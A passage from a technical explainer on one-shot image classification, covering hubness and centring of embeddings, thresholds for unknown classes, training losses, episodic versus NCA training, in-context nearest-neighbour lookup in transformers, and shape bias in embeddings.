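Euclidean distances often have the opposite problem, because they have no upper limit. Fei, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Z-Score Normalization, Hubness, and Few-Shot Learning*, used embeddings of up to 640 numbers, rescaled so that the squared length was also 640. Two such vectors at right angles have a squared distance of 1,280, and exp(−1,280) is zero for practical purposes. The researchers divided the squared distances by a temperature between 16 and 256, choosing the value that worked best on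 validation classes kept out of both training and testing.

### Hubs

Some stored examples, called *hubs*, are the nearest neighbour of far too many queries. In a five-way problem, queries from the other four classes can be wrongly assigned to the hub's class. Vinyals and colleagues noticed hubs in the errors of the ordinary classifier whose embeddings they used for comparison. In some problems it matched queries to one stored image over all others, and these images tended to be cluttered or nearly uniform in colour.

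Hubs are common in high-dimensional data of all kinds. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the five nearest neighbours of other points. The average count is always five. They used skewness to measure how lopsided the counts were. Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 points spread evenly at random in a cube, with Euclidean distance, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. For points from a normal distribution, it reached 19.21 in 100 dimensions.

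In 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.62), although the effect was weaker than in the random data. Radovanović and colleagues link this to the intrinsic dimension of the data. A vector of several hundred numbers may vary in only a few independent ways, and the skewness depends on how many.

Points at the other end of the distribution are never the nearest neighbour of any other point. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, calls them "antihubs". If the only key for a class in a one-shot memory is an antihub, the classifier never predicts that class.

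The basic cause is distance from the middle of the data. Fei and colleagues show that the average squared distance from a stored example to a random query is

(squared distance from the stored example to the mean of the data) + (a constant).

The average squared distance from a stored example to the data is its squared distance from the mean of the data plus a constant. The constant is the same for all stored examples, so an example near the mean has an advantage whatever the query's class. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance is 2 − 2(b · m), where b is the stored example and m is the mean. If m is zero, no stored example has this advantage.

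In many image networks, the mean embedding m is far from zero. The last operation in these networks often replaces negative numbers with zero, so the embeddings have no negative entries and point in broadly similar directions. For example, the vectors (6, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 6) have opposite patterns, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. Subtracting their mean, (4, 4, 4), gives (2, 0, −2) and (−2, 0, 2), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

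That subtraction is called *centring*. The usual remedy is to centre all embeddings on the average of the training images and then rescale them to length 1. Fei and colleagues propose z-score normalisation, a variant that needs no average over other images. It subtracts the mean of a vector's own components from each component, then divides the result by the components' standard deviation. They tested the alternatives on one network per dataset, without retraining it, and measured the skewness of the test images' nearest-neighbour counts.

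| Treatment of embeddings | miniImageNet one-shot accuracy | Skewness | tieredImageNet one-shot accuracy | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 3.22 | 51.1% | 2.70 |
| Rescaling to length 1 | 49.9% | 3.09 | 51.9% | 2.42 |
| Centring on training images, then rescaling | 53.2% | 2.32 | 52.9% | 2.24 |
| Z-score | 52.8% | 2.36 | 53.8% | 2.07 |

In both datasets, lower skewness always went with higher accuracy. This is good evidence that hubs reduce accuracy, but not proof, since each treatment also changes the distances in other ways. Centring on the training images worked less well on tieredImageNet, presumably because the training average is a poor estimate of the middle of the test data. That dataset is a larger selection from ImageNet, and its test classes differ more from its training classes. Centring on the average of the support set gave 52.1% and 52.2%, probably because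 five images are too few to locate the middle.

Fei and colleagues also trained three few-shot systems with the z-score step built in. The step added 1.3 to 5.3 points with one example per class, and 0.2 to 2.5 points with five. The smaller gain with five makes sense if the step corrects errors caused by hubs, since averaging five examples makes it less likely that an unusual one represents the whole class.

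How much centring and rescaling each contribute depends on the network. Rescaling alone had almost no effect on the miniImageNet network in the table. In *SimpleShot* (2019), which popularised both steps in few-shot work, rescaling alone raised the one-shot accuracy of a MobileNet (a network designed for phones) from 53.7% to 59.4%, and adding centring raised it to 61.3%.

These remedies do not always help. *Contrastive Object Detection Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2021) reports that z-score normalisation did not improve the detection of objects in photographs and made training converge less well. Its class prototypes were fixed vectors from a database of general knowledge instead of averages of images. The paper infers from detection accuracy that such vectors are already arranged in a way that prevents hubs.

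Not every hub is harmful. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) attributes the damage to hubs that are often nearest to points of another class. *Query-aware Hub Prototype Learning for Few-Shot 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2025) builds its prototypes from hubs that are relevant to the query and corrects only the bad ones. The task is to label the individual points of a three-dimensional scan, so even one labelled scan supplies many keys, whereas a system with one vector per class has no hubs to pick from.

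To find hubs in a working system, an engineer can run the same number of labelled queries from each class and count how often each stored example is nearest. With 100 queries from each of 20 classes, each stored example should be nearest about 100 times. One that is nearest 600 times is a hub, and one that is never nearest is an antihub. Overall accuracy can look acceptable in both cases because it averages over all the classes.

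### Queries from classes that are not in memory

A threshold is the obvious way to handle queries that belong to none of the available classes, like the drawing of a sixth character in the earlier five-way problem. The system returns a label only if the highest similarity is above some value t, and otherwise reports the input as unrecognised.

The threshold for this decision has to apply to the similarity itself, because the softmax probability depends only on the differences between similarities. Suppose a system multiplies similarities by 20 before the softmax. A query with a similarity of 0.95 to one key and 0.65 to four others gets a probability of 99% for the nearest class. A query with similarities of 0.30 and 0.00 gets the same 99%, although it resembles nothing in memory.

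The right threshold t varies from one embedding to another. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built a system around SigLIP, a network that embeds images and text in the same space. In SigLIP even unrelated pairs have a similarity of about 0.72, so a threshold such as 0.5 would accept everything. Mouchon measured the similarities between unrelated concepts and expressed each query's best match as a deviation from that baseline. This novelty score is about 0.14 for a stored concept and about 1.0 for a new one.

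The system feeds this score to a model that generates dialogue about images. Below 0.35 the model answers from memory, between 0.35 and 0.65 it gives a hedged guess, and above 0.65 it responds that the concept is new to it and requests an explanation. Before calibration, one new image scored 0.39, in the middle band, and the model began to generate made-up content.

Calibrating a threshold takes some queries whose class is in memory and some whose class is not. Suppose the best similarities are 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.61 for five queries with a stored class, and 0.66, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.33 for five without one. A threshold of 0.60 accepts all five queries with a stored class, but also the 0.66 query, which has none. Raising the threshold to 0.68 rejects every query without a stored class, but also rejects the genuine match at 0.61. The better choice depends on whether a wrong label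 or a missed one does more harm.

The AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that a random query with a stored class has a higher similarity than a random query without one. Here that holds in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Mouchon's detector scored 0.966 in a test with 15 stored and 15 new concepts, repeated eight times with different concepts. The conversational model's own estimate of whether it knew the concept scored only 0.618. The probability it gave to answering "yes, I know" scored 0.292, because the model answered yes as confidently for invented concepts as for real ones. A separate detector therefore seems much safer than asking the model. However, the test was small and used text queries about people, places, technical items and fictional things, which are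 presumably easier to tell apart than similar-looking objects.

Another of Mouchon's systems, which classifies images, scores novelty without a lookup. A small network learns to predict an image's full embedding from a partly hidden version, and its error is the novelty score. This score separated training classes from new ones with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0. The two groups' scores differed only modestly in absolute size, so the threshold must again be placed carefully. Mouchon presents both systems as proofs of concept.

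A threshold that suits a small memory can also be too low for a large one. If an unrelated key's similarity to the query has a 1% chance of exceeding t, and the keys are independent, an unknown query gets a false match 5% of the time with 5 keys and 63% of the time with 100. Hubs make false matches more likely, because a key near the mean of the data is fairly similar to everything.

With only one stored example, the system also cannot measure how much a class varies. A single drawing of a character does not show how much other people's drawings of it will differ, so the system has to set its threshold for a match using classes with more examples. The training classes are convenient, but the network has learned to place their examples close together. Genuine matches from new classes are likely to have lower similarities, and a threshold set on the training classes would reject too many of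 them.

The hardest queries come from classes that closely resemble a stored one, such as the missing species in Geirhos and colleagues' iNaturalist test. A threshold strict enough to reject matches with close relatives would probably also reject many correct matches, because two photographs of the same species can differ more than photographs of two related species.

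## Training an embedding or reusing one

How an embedding is trained affects whether two photographs of one species lie closer together than photographs of two related species. An engineer can train a network for the lookup, using pairs, triplets or episodes of labelled images, or reuse one trained for another task, such as classification or recognising altered copies of unlabelled images. Each option has its own loss, which determines which distances gradient descent changes.

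### Five losses and the distances they change

In the formulas below, f(x) is the embedding of image x, and d(x, y) is the squared Euclidean distance between f(x) and f(y).

The Siamese network of Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov trains on pairs of images. It computes the absolute difference between the two embeddings in each component, then uses a weighted sum of these differences to give a probability p that the images belong to the same class. The loss is −log p if the classes match and −log(1 − p) if they differ, so each pair shortens or lengthens a single distance. This training requires only labels for whether two images match, not class names. However, the loss measures all distances on one scale, while a lookup only needs the right key to be closer than the wrong ones. Training therefore also changes distances that already rank correctly.

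A triplet loss works on the ranking directly. Each triplet has an anchor a, an image p of the same class and an image n of a different class:

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin).

The triplet loss has the same form as the memory module's margin loss, with the images p and n in place of stored keys, so minimising it reduces d(a, p) and increases d(a, n). A batch of 20 classes with 20 images each contains 2,888,000 triplets. Most soon have a loss of zero, so the result depends on finding those with a positive loss.

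In an episode, the network compares each query q with the whole support set. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability under the weighted vote or the prototype rule. With one stored example s_c for each class c, and y as the right class, this is

loss = d(q, s_y) + log Σ_c exp(−d(q, s_c)).

The query moves towards the right stored example and away from the others, mostly from the closest wrong one. The loss does not include distances between queries or between stored examples.

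Ordinary classification involves no distances between images at all. The last layer has a weight vector w_c for each training class, and the loss is

loss = −log( exp(w_y · f(x)) / Σ_c exp(w_c · f(x)) ).

After training, the engineer discards the weight vectors and keeps f. Two images of the same class tend to have similar embeddings because training pushed both to match the same w_y. This loss has the advantage of training f to distinguish each image from all the other training classes at once, without special batch sampling.

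Self-supervised training needs no labels. One common version makes two altered copies of every image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and treats the copies a and a′ as the only two members of a class:

loss = −log( exp(cos(a, a′)/τ) / Σ_b exp(cos(a, b)/τ) ),

where τ is a temperature, cos is the similarity of the embeddings, and b runs over a′ and the copies of all other images in the batch. This pulls the two copies together and pushes every other image away, even one that shows the same kind of object. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3, instead trains the network to produce the same output for a small crop of an image as for a larger one. The great attraction of both versions is that unlabelled images are almost unlimited. The risk is that the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, and a network that ignores colour may be a poor choice for identifying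 flowers.

### The case for episodes and a test of it

Vinyals and colleagues trained on episodes on the principle that "test and train conditions should match". If the test consists of five-way one-shot problems, the network should be trained on small problems with few examples. Snell and colleagues likewise say that episodes make training "more faithful to the test environment" and so improve generalisation.

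In practice, training worked best when its episodes had more classes than the test. Snell and colleagues trained on 30-way episodes for five-way one-shot tests. When Chen, Wang and colleagues reran Prototypical Networks on miniImageNet for *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), accuracy was 47.7% with 30-way training and 44.4% with five-way training.

Laenen and Bertinetto tested whether episodes are useful at all. They used the same type of network, a ResNet-12, and compared Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks with a version of neighbourhood component analysis (NCA), the method that Goldberger and colleagues introduced in 2004. NCA has no support set and no queries. Every image i in a batch takes a turn as the query, and all the other images act as stored examples:

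loss for image i = −log( Σ exp(−d(i, j)) over images j of the same class / Σ exp(−d(i, j)) over all images j other than i ).

This is the loss of the weighted vote without dividing the batch into support and query images. The division matters because it keeps the network from learning from the distances between two support images or two query images. For five-shot training, Snell and colleagues used 20 classes with 5 support and 15 query images each, or 400 images. Each class has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of images, so the batch has 3,800 same-class pairs. The episode uses only those that join a query to a support image, which is 15 × 5 = 75 per class and 1,500 in total. The batch also has 76,000 different-class pairs, because there are 190 ways to choose two classes and 20 × 20 = 400 image pairs for each choice. The episode uses 28,500 of them, pairing each of its 300 queries with the 95 support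 images of other classes.

One-shot episodes are even more wasteful. The lower half of this table shows the same calculations for Snell and colleagues' one-shot training, in which each episode has 30 classes, with 1 support image and 15 query images per class.

| Batch | Same-class pairs | Different-class pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 classes, 5 support and 15 query images: available | 3,800 | 76,000 | 100% |
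| Used by the episode | 1,500 | 28,500 | 38% |
| 30 classes, 1 support and 15 query images: available | 3,600 | 111,360 | 100% |
| Used by the episode | 450 | 13,050 | 12% |

The pairs that episodes keep seem to be no more informative than randomly chosen ones. Laenen and Bertinetto tested this by training NCA while discarding a random share of the pairs in each batch. Accuracy fell as they discarded more, and Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks scored about the same as NCA with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs.

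They then compared one-shot accuracy on new classes, in five-way problems. "Best episodes" are the settings that worked best in their own search.

| Training | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks, Snell and colleagues' episodes | 58.91% | 69.28% | 65.75% |
| Prototypical Networks, Snell and colleagues' episodes | 59.78% | 69.94% | 65.80% |
| Matching Networks, best episodes | 60.77% | 71.86% | 66.53% |
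| Prototypical Networks, best episodes | 61.32% | 70.41% | 66.89% |
| Ordinary classification, last layer removed | 62.16% | 69.98% | 66.67% |
| NCA | 62.55% | 72.49% | 68.35% |

NCA leads on all three datasets, scoring 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than the better of the two episodic methods, even after their episodes were tuned. The gap is small, but each figure is uncertain by only about 0.1 points. On miniImageNet, an extra layer during training also helped NCA, but it didn't help the other two methods when Laenen and Bertinetto tried it. The tuning results are further evidence against the matching principle, because both episodic methods did best on one-shot tests after training on five-shot episodes.

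Poorly chosen episode settings reduce accuracy far more than this. With 512 images per batch, one-shot Prototypical Networks scored 58.0% on validation classes when each episode had 8 images per class, and 41.5% when it had 32. With 32, each episode has only 16 classes and uses 7,936 image pairs instead of 28,672. NCA scored 62.8% with the same batch size and has no episode settings to choose.

The number of pairs is only part of the explanation. In one comparison, five-shot episodes with 56,320 pairs beat others with 61,440, probably because they had nearly twice as many same-class pairs, which are much rarer than different-class pairs. The form of the loss also matters. Suppose a batch holds two images of the query's own class, at squared distances of 1 and 4, and two images of other classes, at 2 and 9. The slope of the NCA loss with respect to each squared distance is 0.25 at 1, −0.26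 at 2, and close to zero at 4 and 9. Gradient descent therefore pulls the nearest same-class image closer, pushes the nearest image of another class away, and barely moves the distant same-class image, so a class can stay in several clusters, such as front views and side views of a car. A supervised contrastive loss, in the form that Laenen and Bertinetto describe, pulls equally on both same-class images. They got only 51.05% with such a loss on miniImageNet, although it too compares all the images in a batch.

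The study covers methods that embed each image independently and then apply a fixed rule. The memory-augmented network of Santoro and colleagues had to learn how to store and retrieve labels, which it could not learn from ordinary batches of labelled images.

### Ordinary classifiers as embeddings

Training by ordinary classification does nearly as well as NCA in the table above, and better than the original episodes. *SimpleShot* shows why earlier comparisons made it look much worse. With a four-layer network on miniImageNet, nearest-neighbour lookup on a classifier's raw embeddings got 33.2% of one-shot queries right, while the same lookup on an embedding trained in episodes with the prototype loss got 49.6%. When the embeddings were centred and rescaled to length 1, the scores were 49.7% and 50.1%, which reduced the gap from 16.4 points to 0.4.

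A likely reason is that the classification loss depends on dot products between embeddings and weight vectors, and longer embeddings give larger dot products. An embedding's length can therefore encode the network's confidence, but the lookup treats a difference in length as a difference in content. The prototype loss is computed from the same distances that the lookup uses, so its embedding needs little correction.

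Chen and colleagues found other ways in which comparisons had favoured the newer methods. They trained several systems with the same optimiser and the same random cropping, flipping and recolouring of images. Altering the images in this way raised a plain classifier's accuracy on one-shot miniImageNet from 36.4% to 42.1%. A variant whose last layer uses cosine similarity to the weight vectors scored 48.2%, about the same as Matching Networks at 48.1%. Matching Networks had also improved, from a previously reported 43.6%, partly because Chen and colleagues multiplied the similarities by a constant before the softmax. For both the plain classifier and its cosine variant, they kept the network fixed and trained a new last layer on the support images, so the scores test the embedding but not strictly nearest-neighbour lookup.

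The choice of method mattered less with deeper networks, at least for similar classes. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, one-shot accuracy with a four-layer network ranged from 47.1% for the plain classifier to 62.3% for the best episodic method, but the gap shrank drastically with deeper networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that a deep network already places images of the same class close together, so a special loss helps less.

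Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* that a good embedding matters more than a sophisticated few-shot method. They trained a ResNet-12 to classify all the training classes, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to each support set. This reached 62.0% accuracy on one-shot miniImageNet, about the same as the best episodic system in their comparison. On one-shot tieredImageNet it reached 69.7%, while the best episodic result with the same network was 66.0%.

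The linear classifier contributed little to the one-shot result. On miniImageNet, it scored 58.7% against 56.3% for nearest-neighbour lookup on raw embeddings, but the two performed similarly once the embeddings were scaled to length 1. With five examples per class, the linear classifier was clearly better even with this scaling. One example per class gives a classifier hardly any information about which components of the embedding are useful for telling classes apart, so it can do little better than a lookup.

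Tian and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train on all the classes together. A network with a separate output layer for each small training problem scored 58.5%, against 62.0% for one trained to distinguish all the classes at once. This fits Laenen and Bertinetto's result, since in both cases the embedding improved when training included more comparisons between classes.

Tian and colleagues also raised miniImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 64.8% by training a new copy of the network to reproduce both the correct labels and the first network's probabilities. They suggest that the probabilities carry information about similarity that labels lack. For a picture of a goat, the label identifies only the goat, while the first network gives "horse" a higher probability than "aeroplane".

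Labels made little difference to accuracy. A larger network, ResNet-50, scored 57.6% after training with labels and 56.1% after self-supervised training on the same images with a method called CMC. With five examples per class, the two were level. So even on a small dataset, the network could learn most of what the lookup needs without class names, and self-supervised training can use far more images than any labelled collection contains.

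### Pretrained networks, with and without episodes

Laenen and Bertinetto trained their networks from scratch, which leaves open whether episodes can improve an embedding that is already good. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) recommend using episodes for this purpose. They start from a network pretrained on a large outside collection of images, then train it on up to 200,000 episodes with the prototype loss. For unfamiliar kinds of data, they add a third stage that adjusts the network with a few gradient steps on altered copies of the support images.

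Their main argument is that pretraining makes better networks usable. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, is hard to train on a dataset as small as miniImageNet. A small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, without any episodic training, scored 79.8% on CIFAR-FS. It also scored 97.0% on miniImageNet, but ImageNet contains all the miniImageNet test classes, so that score is weak evidence of how well the network handles new classes.

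The episodic stage gives the network practice on small problems and class labels it did not have before, so an improvement could come from the labels alone. Showing that the episodes themselves helped would require comparing them with NCA or ordinary classification on the same pretrained network and labelled images.

Many recent systems skip the second stage and use the pretrained network as it is. Published comparisons of these networks usually use many labelled examples, so they may not show which network is best for one-shot lookup. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen embeddings for twelve datasets of food, cars, flowers and similar subjects. The average was 93.0% for the largest DINOv3 network, 92.6% for DINOv2 and 93.9% for AM-RADIOv2.5, which combines what several other networks have learned. DINOv3 did better than DINOv2 on birds and slightly worse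 on aircraft.

With differences this small, the ranking could easily change in a one-shot test. A linear classifier with enough examples can learn to ignore embedding components irrelevant to the task, but a nearest-neighbour lookup counts all of them. For example, part of a DINOv3 patch embedding reflects where the patch lies in the picture, which would make patches match because of a shared position, such as the top left corner. *DINO-KNN* removes this part before searching for neighbours.

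*ShellfishNet* (2026) compares five networks by building prototypes from 1, 5, 10 or 20 photographs of each class of marine mollusc and classifying 3,958 test photographs by cosine similarity. DINOv2 was the most accurate at every number of examples, with 83.4% at 20. However, all five networks had first gone through 100 epochs (complete passes through the training images) of supervised training, so the result is evidence that DINOv2 is a good starting point for further training, and only indirect evidence about its frozen embedding. Extra examples also helped some networks more than others. SwinV2-Tiny gained the most, 26 points between 1 and 20 photographs, so a score with 20 examples can be a poor estimate of a score with one.

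When a network has learned from both images and text, a class name can supplement the single example. Tip-Adapter, which *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reimplements, adds the query's similarity scores with the class names to the scores from a weighted vote of the stored examples. Each example's vote has weight exp(−β(1 − s)), where s is its cosine similarity to the query and β controls how quickly the weight falls as s decreases. The same paper centres all embeddings on the support set's average and rescales them, so the corrections popular in 2019 are still in use. It also warns that DINOv3's training images may include test images, because its makers have not documented removing duplicates.

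### How a transformer can learn the lookup itself

In most of the systems so far, an engineer wrote the lookup rule and training only shaped the embedding. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can learn both. It takes a sequence of labelled examples followed by a query and outputs a label for the query, while its weights stay fixed. This ability is called *in-context learning*, though *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that the image classifier of Santoro and colleagues did the same thing before the term existed.

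A transformer's attention layer is already close to a weighted vote. It computes a dot product between the query and the key of each item in the sequence, turns the products into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the items' values. If the values are labels, this average is the same kind of vote that Matching Networks use. To copy only the nearest example's label, the layer must give that example nearly all the weight.

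*One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can find such weights. In its setting, the examples are random points on a sphere and their labels are random, so the only way to predict the target is to find the nearest point and copy its label. The attention layer starts by weighting all the examples equally. Training multiplies the similarities by a growing factor, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the earlier character problem, the two best keys had similarities of 0.83 and 0.67. With a factor of 10, the better key gets five times the weight of the other, and with a factor of 100 it gets almost nine million times the weight. As the factor grows, the layer's error approaches zero.

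The trained layer also behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule on other data, as long as the points lie on the sphere and the labels are bounded. It can fail when an example with a different label is almost as close as the nearest one. The proof relies on a simplified layer with fixed values and an initialisation that stops the query from matching itself. It also assumes that distances between inputs are meaningful. The proof therefore shows that a transformer can learn the lookup, but not that it can learn the embedding.

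Attention can copy the label of one neighbour much more easily than it can take a majority vote among several. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that a single pass through one such layer cannot always give the majority label of the nearest three, five or any larger odd number of examples (up to two fewer than the total). For a vote among three, the layer would have to count the third neighbour fully and the fourth not at all, whatever their distances, but softmax weights fall off smoothly. The same layer succeeds if it can output intermediate results. It selects the nearest example, marks it as used, and repeats until it has enough votes. The paper also proves that gradient descent finds this procedure in a simplified training setup.

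A model can learn to look things up largely independently of the kind of data it will later search. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a transformer to match and copy random vectors, then froze its attention and the processing that follows it. The model still learned to classify Omniglot characters from labelled examples in its input. The matching skill transferred, but the model relied on a separate image network to turn the drawings into embeddings that could be compared.

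### Which training data produce a lookup

Language models learn from ordinary text, which isn't arranged into episodes. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used Omniglot to find out which properties of the data make a network learn to do a lookup without them. Each training sequence had eight labelled drawings and a query. Unlike in Santoro and colleagues' episodes, every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either look up the label in the sequence or memorise it in its weights.

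Two tests distinguished lookup from the use of memorised labels. The first used new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so only lookup could work. The second used training characters that did not appear among the eight examples, so only memorised labels could work. The first test had two classes with four examples each, so it was few-shot rather than one-shot.

Several properties of the data favoured the lookup:

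- In "bursty" sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight examples. The more of these the training data contained, the better the lookup became. A second class also appeared three times, so that the network could not simply return the most common label.
- Raising the number of training classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored characters, strengthened the lookup. Each class became rarer and therefore harder to memorise.
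- Giving a character several possible labels, with one label per sequence, had the same effect.
- So did more variation within a class. Chan and colleagues were surprised by this, because varied drawings make the task harder, but they interfered with memorising more than with looking up.

Most of these changes weakened memorisation as they strengthened the lookup. A network could do both when a few classes were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language. It memorised the common classes and used the lookup for the rest. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, never rose above chance on the lookup test after the same training. They are capable of it, since recurrent networks had learned similar tasks when their training required it.

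The lookup can also disappear. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on sequences of two labelled characters and a query from one of their classes, which is a two-way one-shot problem. Each class again kept the same label throughout training. The researchers tested what the network relied on by swapping the two labels. A network that uses the lookup returns the swapped label, while one that has memorised the labels returns the old one.

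Early in training the network followed the swapped labels. Much later it almost always returned the old label. It had learned to check which of the two labels in the sequence belonged to the query's class, ignoring which drawing each label accompanied. It was not just recalling memorised answers, because it performed near chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence. Such a network is accurate on its training classes but would fail on a new class, because its weights hold no label for it. High accuracy on training classes is therefore not evidence that a network is performing a lookup.

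Singh and colleagues traced the change to the first of the network's two layers. At first this layer attached each drawing to the label after it, and the second layer found the label whose drawing matched the query. Later the first layer stopped attaching drawings to labels, while the second kept selecting and copying labels much as before. The lookup lasted when the query was identical to one of the example images, but matching identical images does not require generalising from one drawing to another.

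Researchers disagree somewhat about what the network computes while the lookup is strongest. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) found weights that resembled one step of gradient descent on a classifier based on similarities to the labelled examples. If such a classifier starts with all predictions at zero and minimises squared error, one step weights each example's label in proportion to the example's similarity to the query. This is again a kind of weighted vote, so the two descriptions may be closer than they sound. In some of the paper's settings, this strategy also faded with longer training.

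Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the Omniglot experiments with networks that reuse their layers, either by applying the same ones several times or by copying them during training. With fixed labels, the lookup appeared early and then declined here too, though these networks kept more of it than an ordinary network of the same depth. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, memorised labels became useless, as in Santoro and colleagues' episodes. All the networks they tested then reached almost 100% accuracy, and the design affected only how soon. Episodes are clearly useful in this kind of training because the network has to learn the lookup as well as the embedding.

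## Checking what the embedding treats as similar

A photograph of a galloping brown horse shows the same species as a photograph of a standing white horse, a similar pose to one of a running dog, and the same colour as one of a brown cow. If the last three are the stored examples, the predicted label depends on how much species, pose and colour each affect the distance between embeddings. Training determines how much each one matters, but nobody can tell by inspecting the network, so an engineer has to find out by experiment.

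### Why similarity needs a choice of features

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in a 1972 essay, translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respect. Counting all the properties they share doesn't avoid this choice, he argued, because every pair of things gets the same count. Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem" of 1969 likewise implies that, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a cygnet as to another duckling.

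Four objects are enough to show this: a red square, a black square, a red circle and a black circle. Each property corresponds to the group of objects that have it, and there are 2⁴ = 16 possible groups, including the empty one.

| Property is true of | Number of properties | Example | Shared by the red square and the black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object | 1 | red and not red | 0 |
| One object | 4 | red and square | 0 |
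| Two objects | 6 | square | 1 |
| Three objects | 4 | red or square | 2 |
| All four objects | 1 | red or not red | 1 |

The two squares share 4 properties. So do the red square and the black circle, although they differ in both colour and shape. One of the properties they share is "red if and only if square", which is true of exactly those two. The count is the same for every pair because a shared property must be true of both objects and can be true or false of each of the other two, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

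Leaving out "red if and only if square" because few people would accept it as a real property means giving it a weight of zero, and the theorem shows only that some such weighting is necessary. *Pictures and Properties*, a philosophical chapter on how pictures resemble their subjects, keeps all the properties and scores the similarity of two things by dividing the total weight of the properties they share by the total weight of the properties that either has. With equal weights, every pair scores 4/12. If "square" and "circle" each count ten times as much as any other property, the two squares score 13/21, or 62%, while the red square and the red circle score 4/30, or 13%. Moving the extra weight to "red" and "black" swaps the two scores.

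Goodman doubted that anyone could fix such weights permanently. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) take this criticism seriously in *Respects for Similarity*, but reply that the weights change in systematic ways that psychologists can study. For example, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when given the context of pets than when given no context.

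In a one-shot system, the embedding determines how much weight each property has in judging similarity. The further a change in a property moves the vector, the more that property counts. In older memory systems, engineers often chose the attributes and matching rules by hand. Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, replaced hand-specified matching with cosine similarity between embeddings in a model of decisions based on stored cases. Accuracy rose by 6 to 17 percentage points on the machine-learning tasks where they compared the two, but they also changed how the memory handles unfamiliar cases, so the embedding may not account for the whole gain. But learned weights reflect whatever helped in training, which may not be what the user cares about.

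### Shape against colour

The choice of features is especially open with only one example. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears the unfamiliar word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbits, animals, white things or that particular rabbit. Developmental psychologists found that children narrow the options partly by favouring shape. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which children saw an object and had to find another one. When the experimenter gave the object a made-up name and asked for "another wug", the children relied more on shape, and less on size or texture, than when the request contained no name.

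In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested one-shot systems for the same preference. They built problems with two stored examples, one matching the query in shape and the other in colour. In one problem, the query was a silver tuning fork, and the memory held a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The score was the share of queries given the label of the same-shape example, so 0.5 means no preference.

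They used two sets of photographs. The first contained objects from laboratory experiments with children, in ten combinations, each on five backgrounds, making 50 problems. The second had 30 problems made from web images of objects on white backgrounds. Both systems used embeddings from Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

| System | Laboratory objects | Web images |
|---|---|---|
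| Nearest-neighbour lookup on Inception embeddings | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Matching Networks on Inception embeddings | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Both systems matched objects by shape more often than by colour. The preference looks stronger in the web scores, but these may partly reflect the kind of object as well as its shape. A black tuning fork has the same shape as a silver one and is also the same kind of object, so an embedding that groups tuning forks for any reason would match them. The laboratory objects are a better test of shape itself, though there were only ten combinations of them.

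The preference came from the embedding. Ritter and colleagues trained Matching Networks on top of fixed Inception networks, and each Matching Network had about the same preference as its Inception network throughout training. Episodic training and context-dependent embeddings therefore did not noticeably change the preference.

Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The average score on the laboratory objects was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.05. That corresponds to only two or three of the 50 problems, though they describe it as strong variability. More usefully, they found that all 15 copies had nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet, so accuracy could not be used to tell which ones relied more on shape. Ritter and colleagues warn against using such a network for one-shot fruit classification without checking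 it first, since colour often distinguishes fruit.

### Shape against texture

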